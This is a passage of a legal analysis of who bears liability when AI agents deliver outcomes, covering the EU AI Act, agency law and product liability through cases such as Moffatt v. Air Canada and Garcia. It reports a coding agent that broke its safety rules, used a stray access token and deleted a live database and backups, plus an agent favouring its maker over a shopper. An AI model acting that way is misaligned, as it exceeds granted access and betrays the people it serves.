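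When the seller runs the software and delivers completed bookings, it is still the provider, and there is a strong case that it is also the deployer, because it operates the system, chooses the model and can switch it off. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the definition of a deployer doesn't limit the type of use, so a provider that uses its own system could also be its deployer. The paper is about companies that use AI inside their own business, but the same reading covers a seller that uses its own agent to fulfil a contract. Similarly, few people would say that a company deploys AI when it hires a law firm whose lawyers draft with an AI tool.

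The argument for holding the buyer responsible depends on the word "authority", which the Act does not define. The clinic group chose to have software deal with its patients, the software acts on the group's behalf, and the group can end the service. If buying results were enough to take a company out of the definition, a firm could shed its duties by changing how it pays, even if the same software still dealt with the same people in the same way.

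Nothing in the definition limits a system to one deployer, so both companies could qualify. Reed and colleagues list the duties that the Act gives deployers of high-risk systems, and in the clinic example no single company is well placed to carry out all of them:

| Duty | Who could carry it out |
|---|---|
| Use the system according to the provider's instructions | The seller, since it runs the agent |
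| Have competent people oversee it | Either, though the clinic group has the medical staff |
| Ensure the quality of the data that goes in | The clinic group, for its list of insured procedures |
| Monitor the system and keep logs | The seller, unless the contract gives the clinic group access |
| Suspend the system if risks emerge | Either, since the seller can switch it off and the clinic group can stop sending it patients |

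The duty about data applies only to the extent that the deployer controls the data, which suggests that the Act's drafters expected control to be divided. It makes most sense to treat both companies as deployers when the buyer supplies data, configures the agent and lets it speak to the public. When the buyer receives only a finished document, it makes more sense to treat the seller alone as the deployer.

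The buyer could even become a provider. If the clinic group named the agent itself and presented it to patients as the clinics' assistant, it would be putting a system that it "has developed", meaning commissioned, into service under its own name, at least if the seller built the agent to order. *Responsible AI in Business* takes a broad view and counts a company as a provider even if it only wraps existing AI software in its own product and offers that to customers. Many buyers want an agent that carries their brand, and on this view the branding could bring them heavier duties than handing over the work does.

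Much of this has limited effect for now, because most of a deployer's duties apply only to high-risk systems. An ordinary booking agent probably isn't high-risk, but one that sorted emergency patients by urgency would be, because that use is on the Act's list. The list also includes recruitment. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), an agent that screens applications or routes interview scheduling according to applicants' attributes is high-risk whatever its provider calls it. A seller that charges for each interview booked could therefore be covered by the high-risk rules. The American dispute in *Mobley v. Workday* also concerns recruitment.

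The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They now start on December 2, 2027 for the uses on the list, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Buyers and sellers who sign a three-year contract today will need to decide who the deployer is before the contract ends.

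Even then, a deployer that breaks its duties does not automatically owe compensation to the person harmed. The Act relies on fines, and the EU dropped a proposed directive on liability for AI. An injured person would have to sue under national law, where a court might treat the breach as evidence of carelessness. If the clinic group had access to logs showing that the agent invented fasting times and did nothing, the patient's lawyers would probably argue that the group had been careless, whether or not the Act made it a deployer.

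## Whether the seller or the software counts as the buyer's agent

Agency law can make one person liable for what another does on their behalf, which gives a patient another way to claim against the clinic group. If the outcome seller is the group's legal agent, the group may have to pay for the seller's mistakes even though it neither saw nor directed the work. That would defeat the second premise of the thinning argument without relying on a non-delegable duty. Agency law also bears on the sixth premise, that software cannot answer for itself, because at least one company has tried to avoid a claim by blaming its chatbot.

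### What makes someone a legal agent

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law, an agency exists when one person, the principal, and another, the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. A company can be either one. Lawyers, estate agents and insurance brokers are legal agents of their clients for at least some purposes.

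An agent's authority determines what the agent can do in the principal's name. Actual authority covers what the principal has told the agent to do and whatever the agent can reasonably understand the task to include. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent who has up to $100 to send a document that must arrive by 10 a.m. If the agent pays UPS $95 instead of the postal service $75 because the mail has been unreliable lately, the agent has probably stayed within that authority. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded it and owes the principal the extra $50.

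Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. For example, a shop that puts a stranger behind its till can't tell customers afterwards that the stranger had no right to take their money.

An agent also owes the principal a duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai imagine an agent with $10,000 to buy 100 widgets who finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference. An outcome seller with this duty would have to put the clinic group's interests ahead of its own. Charging $2 per booking would not be disloyal, because the group agreed to it. But a seller that noticed its software was getting bookings by giving false answers, and didn't tell the group, would probably breach the duty.

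### Whether the seller qualifies

An independent contractor can also be a legal agent. An estate agent, for example, decides how to market a house but still speaks for its owner. The owner usually isn't liable for the agent's careless driving on the way to a viewing, but may well be liable for what the agent tells a buyer about the roof.

A pure outcome sale probably fails the test for actual agency, because the buyer lacks control. A comment in the Restatement distinguishes a principal from an ordinary purchaser of services by the power to give instructions while the work is under way. The clinic group pays for completed bookings and gives no such instructions. Fin's buyers are much closer to being principals, since they write the procedures that the software follows and can presumably rewrite them. Commercial contracts often state that neither company is the other's agent, but under the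 Restatement that wording doesn't settle the question.

Patients may not need to prove actual agency, though, because apparent authority may be enough. The clinic group put the software on its own phone line and website, so a patient who gets a message about an appointment has good reason to think the sender speaks for the clinics. The law firm FKKS expects third parties to make this argument against businesses that use AI agents to deal with customers. Under section 7.08 of the Restatement, a principal is liable when an agent with apparent authority commits a wrong, such as making a careless false statement, by communicating with a third party. The principal is liable even if it didn't control how the agent did the work. The rule therefore suits harm C, the wrong advice about insurance, which the non-delegable duty probably doesn't cover.

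American patients can make a similar argument about harm A, the injury after wrong instructions. Many hospitals staff their emergency rooms with doctors who are independent contractors. Courts in many states still let an injured patient sue the hospital if it presented itself as the provider of the care and the patient reasonably believed the doctors were its own staff. A patient who received fasting instructions in the clinics' name is in much the same position. Hospitals have sometimes defeated these claims by having patients sign a form stating that the doctors are independent. A clinic group might try the same with a line in the chat window naming the company that supplies the assistant, and a patient's claim could then depend on whether anyone would have noticed that line.

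### Why the software is not a legal agent

The software itself is still not an agent in law, because an agent is by definition a person who consents to the arrangement, and a program can't consent. A comment to section 1.04 of the Restatement describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way that nobody anticipated, its user is in the same position as the user of any other faulty instrument. Riedl and Desai add that human agents behave partly because they can face financial and criminal penalties, which software cannot.

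The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted in some form, confusingly uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract that binds the companies using them, even if no human knew about it. The official comment calls the program a tool and holds whoever uses it responsible for the results. It also acknowledges that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves courts free to read the definition accordingly.

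The sixth premise is true, but it doesn't help the companies. Because software can't be held responsible, the law attributes what it does to the person using it. In an outcome sale, it is harder to tell who that person is. The software is the clinic group's instrument when the clinics' receptionists run it, but more naturally the seller's when the seller does. In that case, to hold the clinic group responsible, the patient has to show that the seller spoke for the group.

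### When the software exceeds its instructions

With a human agent, the law can divide a loss between the principal and an agent who broke the rules. Software has no money and no authority to exceed, so the whole loss stays with the people and companies around it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident that resembles harm B. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with its login credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume holding the company's live database. The backups were stored close enough to be deleted too. The deletion took about nine seconds, and the platform did not require confirmation.

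PocketOS had given the AI agent explicit safety rules, and the agent broke them. If an employee had done this, a lawyer would first ask what the employee was authorized to do. Here the useful questions are ordinary negligence questions about who left a powerful token where the AI agent could find it and why the platform required no confirmation. In harm B, the clinic group could argue that the seller was its legal agent, exceeded its authority by deleting the database, and owes the $400,000. But a contract can limit a legal agent's duties, so a cap or a lost-data exclusion like Sierra's would probably still apply.

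*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company can be liable for harm caused by an AI agent even if it couldn't have foreseen the agent's strange behaviour. A defendant only has to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. The paper cites *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole and a lamp fell in and exploded, burning a boy. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, and that was enough for liability. On this reasoning, there have been enough published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions that a company deploying one ought to expect more. Blycha and colleagues are promoting their own system for registering AI agents to identifiable owners, but this part of their argument rests on long-settled cases. It also weakens Matthias's claim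 that nobody controls a learning machine enough to answer for it, at least for negligence.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case about a company blaming its software is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to an airline web page that ruled out refunds after travel. Air Canada refused the refund. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

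*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but those words were the tribunal's summary of the airline's argument. The airline had said that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and it never explained why. The tribunal held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

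The decision helps the patients in harm C because Moffatt, like them, lost only money and recovered it because of a careless statement. But it is weak authority, because the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts and Air Canada filed little evidence. Nobody suggested that an outside company ran the chatbot, so the tribunal never had to consider an outcome seller. Its reasoning about websites would cover a seller's agent on the clinics' site, but it fits less easily when the agent phones patients from the seller's own system.

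### Google's AI summaries

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich went further than the Canadian tribunal and gave reasons that matter for a chain of companies (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned two of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for a publishing house with the German word for "scam", and the summary for that search began by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious practices. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies, a connection that none of the web pages behind the summary made. The source that Google listed first didn't mention the publisher at all.

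Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the links. The court disagreed and treated the summary as Google's own statement, because the AI had selected, weighed and reworded the material and added claims that none of its sources contained. Readers had no particular reason to check a complete answer, and the court observed that the feature would be much less useful if they had to. It also reasoned that limiting Google's duty to obvious violations would leave victims of less obvious errors without protection, because they couldn't sue websites that had never made the claim.

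Connor (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, reported a ruling that technology companies are responsible for the answers their AI gives. The decision is narrower than that. It is an interim injunction about two summaries, ordering Google to stop making the false claims or face fines of up to €250,000 per violation. German law doesn't require fault for such an order, and the court awarded no damages. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the ruling's theory of liability unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary.

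Other German judges may not follow the ruling. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) compares it with a Berlin decision from four days later, in which the court refused to treat similar summaries as the search engine's own commercial statements. The two rulings don't directly conflict, because the Berlin claims concerned trademarks and unfair competition, but the Berlin judges thought users understand the summaries as a digest of other people's websites.

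The Munich court attributed the summary to Google on two grounds, which would point to different companies in an outcome sale. The first was that Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, as the clinic group did for its patients. The second was that only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. In the clinic example, only the seller and the model developer could do that. The court did not have to choose between the two grounds because both applied to Google.

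### Workday's hiring software

*Mobley v. Workday* is the closest of the three cases to an outcome sale, because Workday supplied its software to the businesses that made the decisions. Derek Mobley sued Workday for discrimination after applying for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its screening tools. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The alleged agent is the company, which is consistent with the Restatement, although FKKS writes that the court saw the AI tools as potential agents.

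The judge relied on the wording of the federal discrimination laws, which count an employer's agent as an employer. Workday's customers had allegedly handed it the job of rejecting applicants, a traditional part of hiring, and its software did more than apply fixed criteria mechanically. The same reasoning would apply more strongly to a seller that delivers a finished shortlist for a fee, because the employer would see less of the selection process than Workday's customers did.

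Agency usually makes the principal answer for the agent. Here the agent can be liable too, so the applicant gains a defendant, and the employers remain responsible for the work they delegate. But this depends on discrimination statutes. No similar provision would make a booking company liable for a wrong fasting time, though the patient can still sue the seller for its own negligence. The 2024 ruling decided only that Mobley's claim could proceed. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age-discrimination claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, again without deciding whether the tools discriminated.

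### Laws and regulators that reject the excuse

California has written the result of the Air Canada case into AB 316. Since January 1, 2026, the statute has stopped defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. They keep their other defences, such as disputing causation, arguing that the harm was unforeseeable, or showing that someone else was at fault. The clinic group can't blame the software, but it can blame the seller, and the seller can blame an out-of-date insurance list. AB 316 also doesn't create liability, so if everyone took reasonable care, the patients in harm C have no better claim in negligence than before.

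Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, rejected the same excuse at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026. Brinsa quotes him as promising to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson said that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions. PocketOS does not fit that account well, because its agent did break its written rules. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Ferguson also argued that this is not the time for new laws, and the agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR.

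Ferguson's record suggests that blame would fall on whoever directs the tool. In 2024, as a commissioner, he voted against penalising Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake consumer reviews. The Commission set aside the order against Rytr in December 2025 and quoted his dissent. According to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, the dissent warned against condemning a tool because someone might use it for fraud. A model developer could rely on that reasoning, but an outcome seller would find it harder because it uses the tool itself rather than handing it to customers.

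As Brinsa notes, no rule or court decision yet backs Ferguson's remarks. Private individuals can't sue under the FTC Act, so the patients in harm C would depend on the FTC to act for them. Bills on AI agents are pending in Congress, including Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act (see *Proposals to settle who answers*).

### Wrongs that require intent

Treating software as an instrument works less well when the law requires a guilty state of mind. The main US hacking law applies to someone who intentionally gets into a computer without permission. If an AI agent does this on its own initiative, perhaps nobody intended it. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and that current law might hold nobody responsible (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, citing a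 Bloomberg article).

Weil's warning has a parallel in the clinics. A receptionist who knows that a procedure isn't covered and tells the patient otherwise commits fraud, and a court can add punitive damages. If the booking agent sends the same message, no person knows it is false, so the patient must rely on a negligence claim. This gap comes from replacing people with software, and it would remain if receptionists sent the software's messages without knowing they were wrong.

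In a 2024 article, Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They propose that courts hold the people behind the software to objective standards instead of looking for a state of mind. Courts could ask whether those people took reasonable care to reduce the risk, or presume that they intended the foreseeable results. That would close much of the gap in harm C. The main objection is that an outcome sale has several parties behind the software. Presuming that someone intended to mislead patients is a serious accusation, and the clinic group, the seller and the model developer could each argue, with some justification, that it should fall on one of the others.

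### Software as an agent, a duty-bearer or a person

Lawyers have written little about these questions compared with computer scientists. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, narrowed more than 3,000 search results to 21 peer-reviewed papers and class only five as legal analysis. Three of the five draw on agency law, each in a different way.

Anat Lior (2020) proposes treating AI like an employee, so that the person or company behind it is vicariously liable for the harm it does. Schneier similarly argues that if a company would be liable for its human writers, letting it off when it uses AI would reward it for replacing them. Both comparisons assume employees, but a clinic group that hired an outside call centre would often escape liability for the call centre's staff under the contractor rule. Treating software like a human worker would therefore make the seller liable,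 but wouldn't by itself make the buyer liable. That would still be an improvement for a patient who can't prove that the seller tested its software carelessly.

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) instead uses agency law to diagnose the problems of delegating to AI. Anyone who delegates faces an agent who knows more than they do, has discretion and may have different interests. The usual remedies are incentives, monitoring and punishment, but Kolt doubts they will work well on software that is hard to interpret and acts very fast. That is a good reason for the clinic group not to rely on managing the software. Kolt's doubts apply less to the seller, which has revenue, a reputation and engineers who can change what the software does.

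Riedl and Desai want developers to build some of agency law into the software, above all loyalty and disclosure. In one example, a shopper asks for an item under $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and at $450 and picks the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that shop. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, and the shopper may never learn of the cheaper offer. In an outcome sale, it isn't obvious whom the software should be loyal to, because the seller runs it, the clinic group pays for it, and the patient confides in it. Even if developers settled that, loyal software could still get a fasting time wrong, and someone would have to pay for the harm.

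*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, goes further and proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. Developers would build agents to refuse orders to break important laws. Köbis and colleagues found that language models carried out far more requests to cheat than human agents did, and building agents to refuse could restore the check that was lost. The proposal would help less after a loss, because an AI agent with no assets can't pay damages and the patient would still need a company to sue.

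The remaining proposal would make AI systems legal persons, as companies are. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but the Commission didn't take up the idea. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue, partly because an AI with something to lose would have a reason to cooperate with people. They are writing about future systems with goals of their own, not booking software.

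Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant objected in 2017 that companies could use such persons to shield themselves from liability. Suppose the seller in the clinic example registered its booking agent as a legal person and gave it a bank account holding $10,000. The patient in harm A could win a $1,000,000 judgment against the agent and collect 1% of it. Courts sometimes look past a shell company to its owners and might do the same here, but the patient is better off under the present rule, with no shell between the patient and the seller.

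### The clinic's wrong advice about insurance

In harm C the booking agent wrongly tells 1,000 patients that their insurance covers a procedure, and each of them loses $300. The patients have several possible claims against the clinic group:

| Basis of the claim | Clinics' receptionists use the software | Seller delivers completed bookings |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic group's own carelessness, such as an out-of-date list of insured procedures | Clinic group liable | Clinic group liable |
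| Carelessness in producing or sending the message | Clinic group liable for its receptionist | Clinic group liable if the seller was careless and appeared to speak for it |
| A price the clinics quoted | Clinic group bound | Clinic group bound |
| A deliberate lie | Clinic group liable if the receptionist knew | Usually nobody, because no person knew |

Most of these claims depend on negligent misrepresentation, an exception to the reluctance of English and American courts to compensate pure economic loss. American courts vary in how readily they apply this exception to consumers. A patient also has to show that relying on the message was reasonable. The clinic group could argue that everyone knows to check with their insurer, much as Google argued that everyone knows to check the links. That argument would be stronger if the message had told patients to check.

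The patient must also have lost something by believing the message. A patient who would otherwise have declined the procedure, or had it done for less elsewhere, lost money because of the error, but one who would have gone ahead anyway would still have owed the $300.

The wording of the message can matter more than who ran the software. "Your insurance covers this" is a statement about another company's policy, and if it is wrong, the patient normally has to prove carelessness. "You will pay nothing" looks more like a price. If the patient accepts it and the clinic then sends a bill, the patient can argue that the clinic group is bound by its quote, even if no one was careless. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, it does not matter that no human saw the message. But the group could reply that no reasonable patient would think a booking assistant was waiving the bill for an operation.

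If all the claims succeeded, the clinic group would owe $300,000. Under a cap of twelve months' fees, it could recover at most $100,000 of that from the seller, and nothing if its own list caused the error. In practice the clinic group would probably pay much less, because few people hire a lawyer over $300. To recover the money, the patients would need a class action, a regulator willing to take up their case, or a cheap tribunal like the one that heard Moffatt's claim.

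## Whether a finished outcome is a product or a service

Almost every claim described so far requires the injured patient to prove that somebody was careless. Strict liability for defective products could remove that requirement. According to the fourth premise of the thinning argument, this law does not cover services, and a seller that charges for completed bookings seems to provide one. The premise is partly true in the United States. In the European Union it is probably false for harm A, the injury, if the seller's agent first goes into use after December 9, 2026. The new EU rules do not cover the clinic group's deleted database or patients who lost only money.

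### Three kinds of defect

American courts recognise three kinds of defect, as Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain:

- An item has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its maker's own design, like a bottle with a hairline crack that explodes when someone picks it up.
- It has a design defect if it matches the design but the design itself is unsafe, usually because a reasonable alternative would have avoided the danger.
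- It has a warning defect if it comes with inadequate instructions or warnings.

Only manufacturing defects reliably lead to strict liability. Gabison and Xian note that courts often judge a design by comparing it with the alternatives, which is close to asking whether the designer was careful. Courts usually judge warnings by what was reasonable, too. But the injured person also has the advantage of being able to sue any company in the supply chain, including a distributor that had no say in the design.

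The patient in harm A could compare the wrong fasting time to the cracked bottle. The seller meant every patient to get the right time, and one in 10,000 didn't. The seller would reply that the same software wrote the right messages and the wrong one, so occasional errors are part of the design and not a departure from it. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, concedes that the distinction between manufacturing and design defects doesn't fit AI neatly, but sees a compelling case for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. The patient's lawyers would then have to trace one wrong fasting time back to bad data, which would be very difficult with a large language model.

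A design claim is easier. The seller could have made the agent copy fasting times from a table that the clinics' nurses had approved, instead of letting the model write them. That alternative is cheap and a jury could understand it. But the same evidence would also be strong evidence of negligence, so calling the software a product would help the patient less than the phrase "strict liability" suggests.

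A warning claim would probably depend on who got the warning. Sellers warn the buyer in their standard terms that the output may be inaccurate, but the patient never sees those terms.

### Why services are different

The Restatement (Third) of Torts excludes services from product liability. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* quotes its rule that services, "even when provided commercially, are not products". Someone injured by a service normally has to prove negligence.

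The reasons for treating products more strictly go back to a 1944 California case, *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling*, in which a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor argued that the bottler should pay whether or not it had been careless. It could anticipate the danger better than the waitress, she had no way to investigate its factory, and it could spread the cost of injuries across all its customers. A doctor or plumber, by contrast, usually deals with one client at a time and can't promise a good result. A patient, for example, may get worse even under perfect care.

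A company that sells completed bookings is more like the bottler. It handles 50,000 bookings a year for this clinic group with the same software, which patients can't inspect. It can also spread the cost of injuries across those bookings. If the agent sends five wrong instructions a year and one in 500 of them leads to a $1,000,000 injury, the expected cost is $10,000 a year, or 20 cents on each $2 booking.

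Gabison and Xian suggest that agents become more like services as they grow more autonomous, and that negligence with vicarious liability may suit them better than strict liability. But they also describe the case for strict liability, which is that users are badly placed to find an agent's defects and often couldn't fix them. Providers object that they can't anticipate how customers will use an agent. That objection is fair when the provider sells a tool, but a company that sells outcomes runs the agent itself and knows what it is for.

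### The same software, sold two ways

If the seller licenses its booking software to the clinics and a receptionist uses it to send a patient the wrong fasting time, the patient can argue that the seller put a defective product on the market. If the seller instead keeps the software and sells completed bookings, it can say that it never sold the software to anyone, even if the code, the model and the error are identical.

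Courts dealt with a similar problem in the 1960s. In *Magrine v. Krasnica* (1967), a New Jersey court refused to hold a dentist strictly liable when a needle with a hidden flaw broke in a patient's jaw, because the dentist had used the needle rather than sold it. In *Newmark v. Gimbel's* (1969), New Jersey's highest court let a customer bring a strict liability claim against a hair salon over a perm lotion that she said had injured her scalp. The court reasoned that she was buying the lotion along with the hairdresser's work, whereas a dentist's patients pay mainly for professional skill.

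The outcome seller resembles the dentist because it uses its software without handing it over to the customer. But a dentist normally buys needles from a manufacturer, so an injured patient can sue the manufacturer instead. An outcome seller often builds its own agent, in which case nobody has sold the finished agent. The only product sold may be the underlying model, and the fault may lie elsewhere. In that case, selling the outcome could remove a product claim that the patient would have had if the clinics had licensed the software.

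The patient can argue that the agent is a product because she types into it on the clinics' website, much as anyone uses an app. A company can be strictly liable for a product it distributes without selling, such as a free sample, so it shouldn't matter that the clinic group pays per booking. This argument gets weaker the further the victim is from the software. Crosby sells finished non-disclosure agreements, and someone harmed by a bad clause in one has never used Crosby's software.

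The patient might also lose in the tool version. Under the Restatement, a product is normally a physical thing, and something intangible counts only if its distribution and use are similar enough to those of a physical thing. The UIC article cites a reporters' note that many commentators wanted software to qualify. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says that courts have typically viewed software as a service and that it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. So in the United States, selling an outcome may take away a claim that was already doubtful.

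### Garcia and the chatbot cases

The best-known American ruling on the question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with chatbot characters on the app Character.AI. She sued the app's maker and Google, and the maker argued that its chatbot was a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the product claims go ahead. According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the judge treated the app as a product because the complaint traced the harm to alleged defects in its design. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that, under the ruling, the app is a product only where the defect comes from its design, not from the ideas or expressions in it.

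That limit could be a problem for the patient in harm A, who complains that the message was wrong. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on a mushroom encyclopedia, ate poisonous mushrooms, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher was not strictly liable because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, and suggested that software might be closer to the charts when it fails to do what its designers intended. The patient's lawyers would therefore do better to challenge the decision to let a model write medical instructions without an approved source than to challenge the message itself.

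Lawyers disagree about how much *Garcia* decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) guide presents it as confirmation that courts are extending an approach they first took to social media platforms, in which they look at how the software is designed and what it does. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says it is still an open question whether the chatbot was a product, and reports that the case settled before the court reached the merits. The judge was deciding only whether the claims could proceed, and at that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

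Higher courts will probably have to decide this question. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI over psychological harm that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT, according to the National Law Review. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service" in its filings there. According to a National Law Review analysis, that description would probably decide the product claims if the court accepts it. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT can't be a product, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If courts treat ChatGPT as a service even though people use it directly, a company that sells only completed bookings would have a stronger argument that it provides a service too.

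The model developer's position is also uncertain. The Florida judge allowed a claim against Google as a component maker because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and played a substantial part in integrating it. The claim would not have been allowed if the app had only used technology similar to what Google had already made public. A developer that only licenses a standard model to the booking company falls somewhere between these two cases. It supplies a component, but it may have had no role in deciding to use it to write fasting instructions.

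### Lost data and lost money in American law

Treating a finished outcome as a product would do little for the victims of the other two harms. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the operators of several oil tankers sued over turbines that had damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer has no product liability in tort for such a loss, because the buyer has essentially not received what they paid for and can protect against that by contract. Most states have some version of this economic loss rule.

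In harm B, where the agent deletes the booking database, the clinic group could argue that the software damaged separate property. American courts disagree about whether electronic records count as property for this purpose. Even if the database does count, the clinic group agreed to a cap on liability and perhaps an exclusion for lost data, and courts usually enforce such terms between businesses when nobody has been hurt. The clinic group could therefore probably recover only what its contract allows, whether it bought a finished outcome or licensed the software.

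In harm C, the patients were not injured and lost only the $300 each of them paid. Product liability doesn't cover that loss. The traditional reason for caution about liability for purely financial losses is that one careless statement can reach any number of strangers and cost them any amount. That reason is weak here because the agent sent each message to one patient the clinics already knew, and the total loss was $300,000.

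Patients may do better under state consumer protection laws, which don't depend on whether the software was a product. Every state bans deceptive business practices in some form, most let consumers sue, and a number don't require proof that the business meant to deceive. Some states exempt medical care, although a false statement about what a procedure will cost looks more like billing than medical care.

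### The European directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and settles much of what American courts still dispute. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product however the supplier delivers it, and its preamble specifically includes software that customers use through the cloud or buy as a service. If the clinics' receptionists used the seller's software, the seller would be a manufacturer, strictly liable for injuries that a defect caused.

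The directive does not apply to "services as such", which gives an outcome seller the same opening as in the United States. But its definitions make that argument much harder:

| Provision | What it covers | In the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Includes a company that develops a product "for their own use" | The seller, even if it never licenses the agent to anyone |
| Putting into service | The first commercial use in the EU of a product that nobody has yet put on the market | The seller starting to take bookings with its own agent |
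| Related service | A digital service that a product needs for one of its functions, treated as a component | A live data feed that the agent needs to confirm insurance |
| Component | Any item built into a product, physical or not | The licensed model |

Together, these provisions mean that a seller probably can't avoid the product rules by keeping the software and selling only its results. The EU's Court of Justice had already taken a similar view under the 1985 law. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital made its own fluid for flushing donor kidneys, and a defective batch ruined a kidney before a transplant. The court held that the product rules applied even though the hospital had never sold the fluid and had used it only to treat patients. The hospital resembles the outcome seller more than the New Jersey dentist does, because the hospital and the outcome seller both made the thing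 they used.

In *Dutrueux* (2011), a heated mattress burned a 13-year-old during surgery in France. The court held that the hospital, which had used the mattress but not made it, was outside the EU rules on producers, though French law could still make it pay. The clinic group would normally be outside those rules too, but it could become a manufacturer if it commissioned the agent or presented itself as the maker by putting its own name on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), from a French trade publication, stresses the same point for any company that sells an agent under its own brand. So putting its name on an agent could make a buyer both a provider under the AI Act and strictly liable for injuries.

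The seller can also argue that the defect was in the information rather than the software. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on a mistake very similar to the one in harm A. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction and sued the publisher. The court decided that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the inaccurate advice was a service, separate from the printed paper.

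The new directive also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. An AI agent is different because the software itself writes the message, and according to the preamble, software can cause damage "through its execution". A manufacturer also remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. So the patient has the better argument, unless the agent only passed on a wrong fasting time from a leaflet the clinics had written. No court has ruled on this under the new directive.

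### When the new rules apply

According to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, the directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Member states must write it into national law by the same date. Until a country does so, a patient generally can't rely on the directive to sue a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

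An agent that was already taking bookings in November stays under the 1985 law, which wasn't written for cloud software. That can change if the seller substantially modifies it, including through an update or the system's continued learning. Where product safety law sets no other test, a modification is substantial if it changes what the product does in a way the maker didn't foresee in its risk assessment and increases the danger or creates a new one. A seller that planned for regular model upgrades could argue that replacing the model isn't a substantial modification. Patients of the same clinic could therefore have different rights for years, depending on when the seller launched the agent.

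England is outside the EU and still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers goods and electricity. Software that a seller runs on its own servers is probably neither, so the patient in an English clinic would rely on negligence and the clinic group's non-delegable duty.

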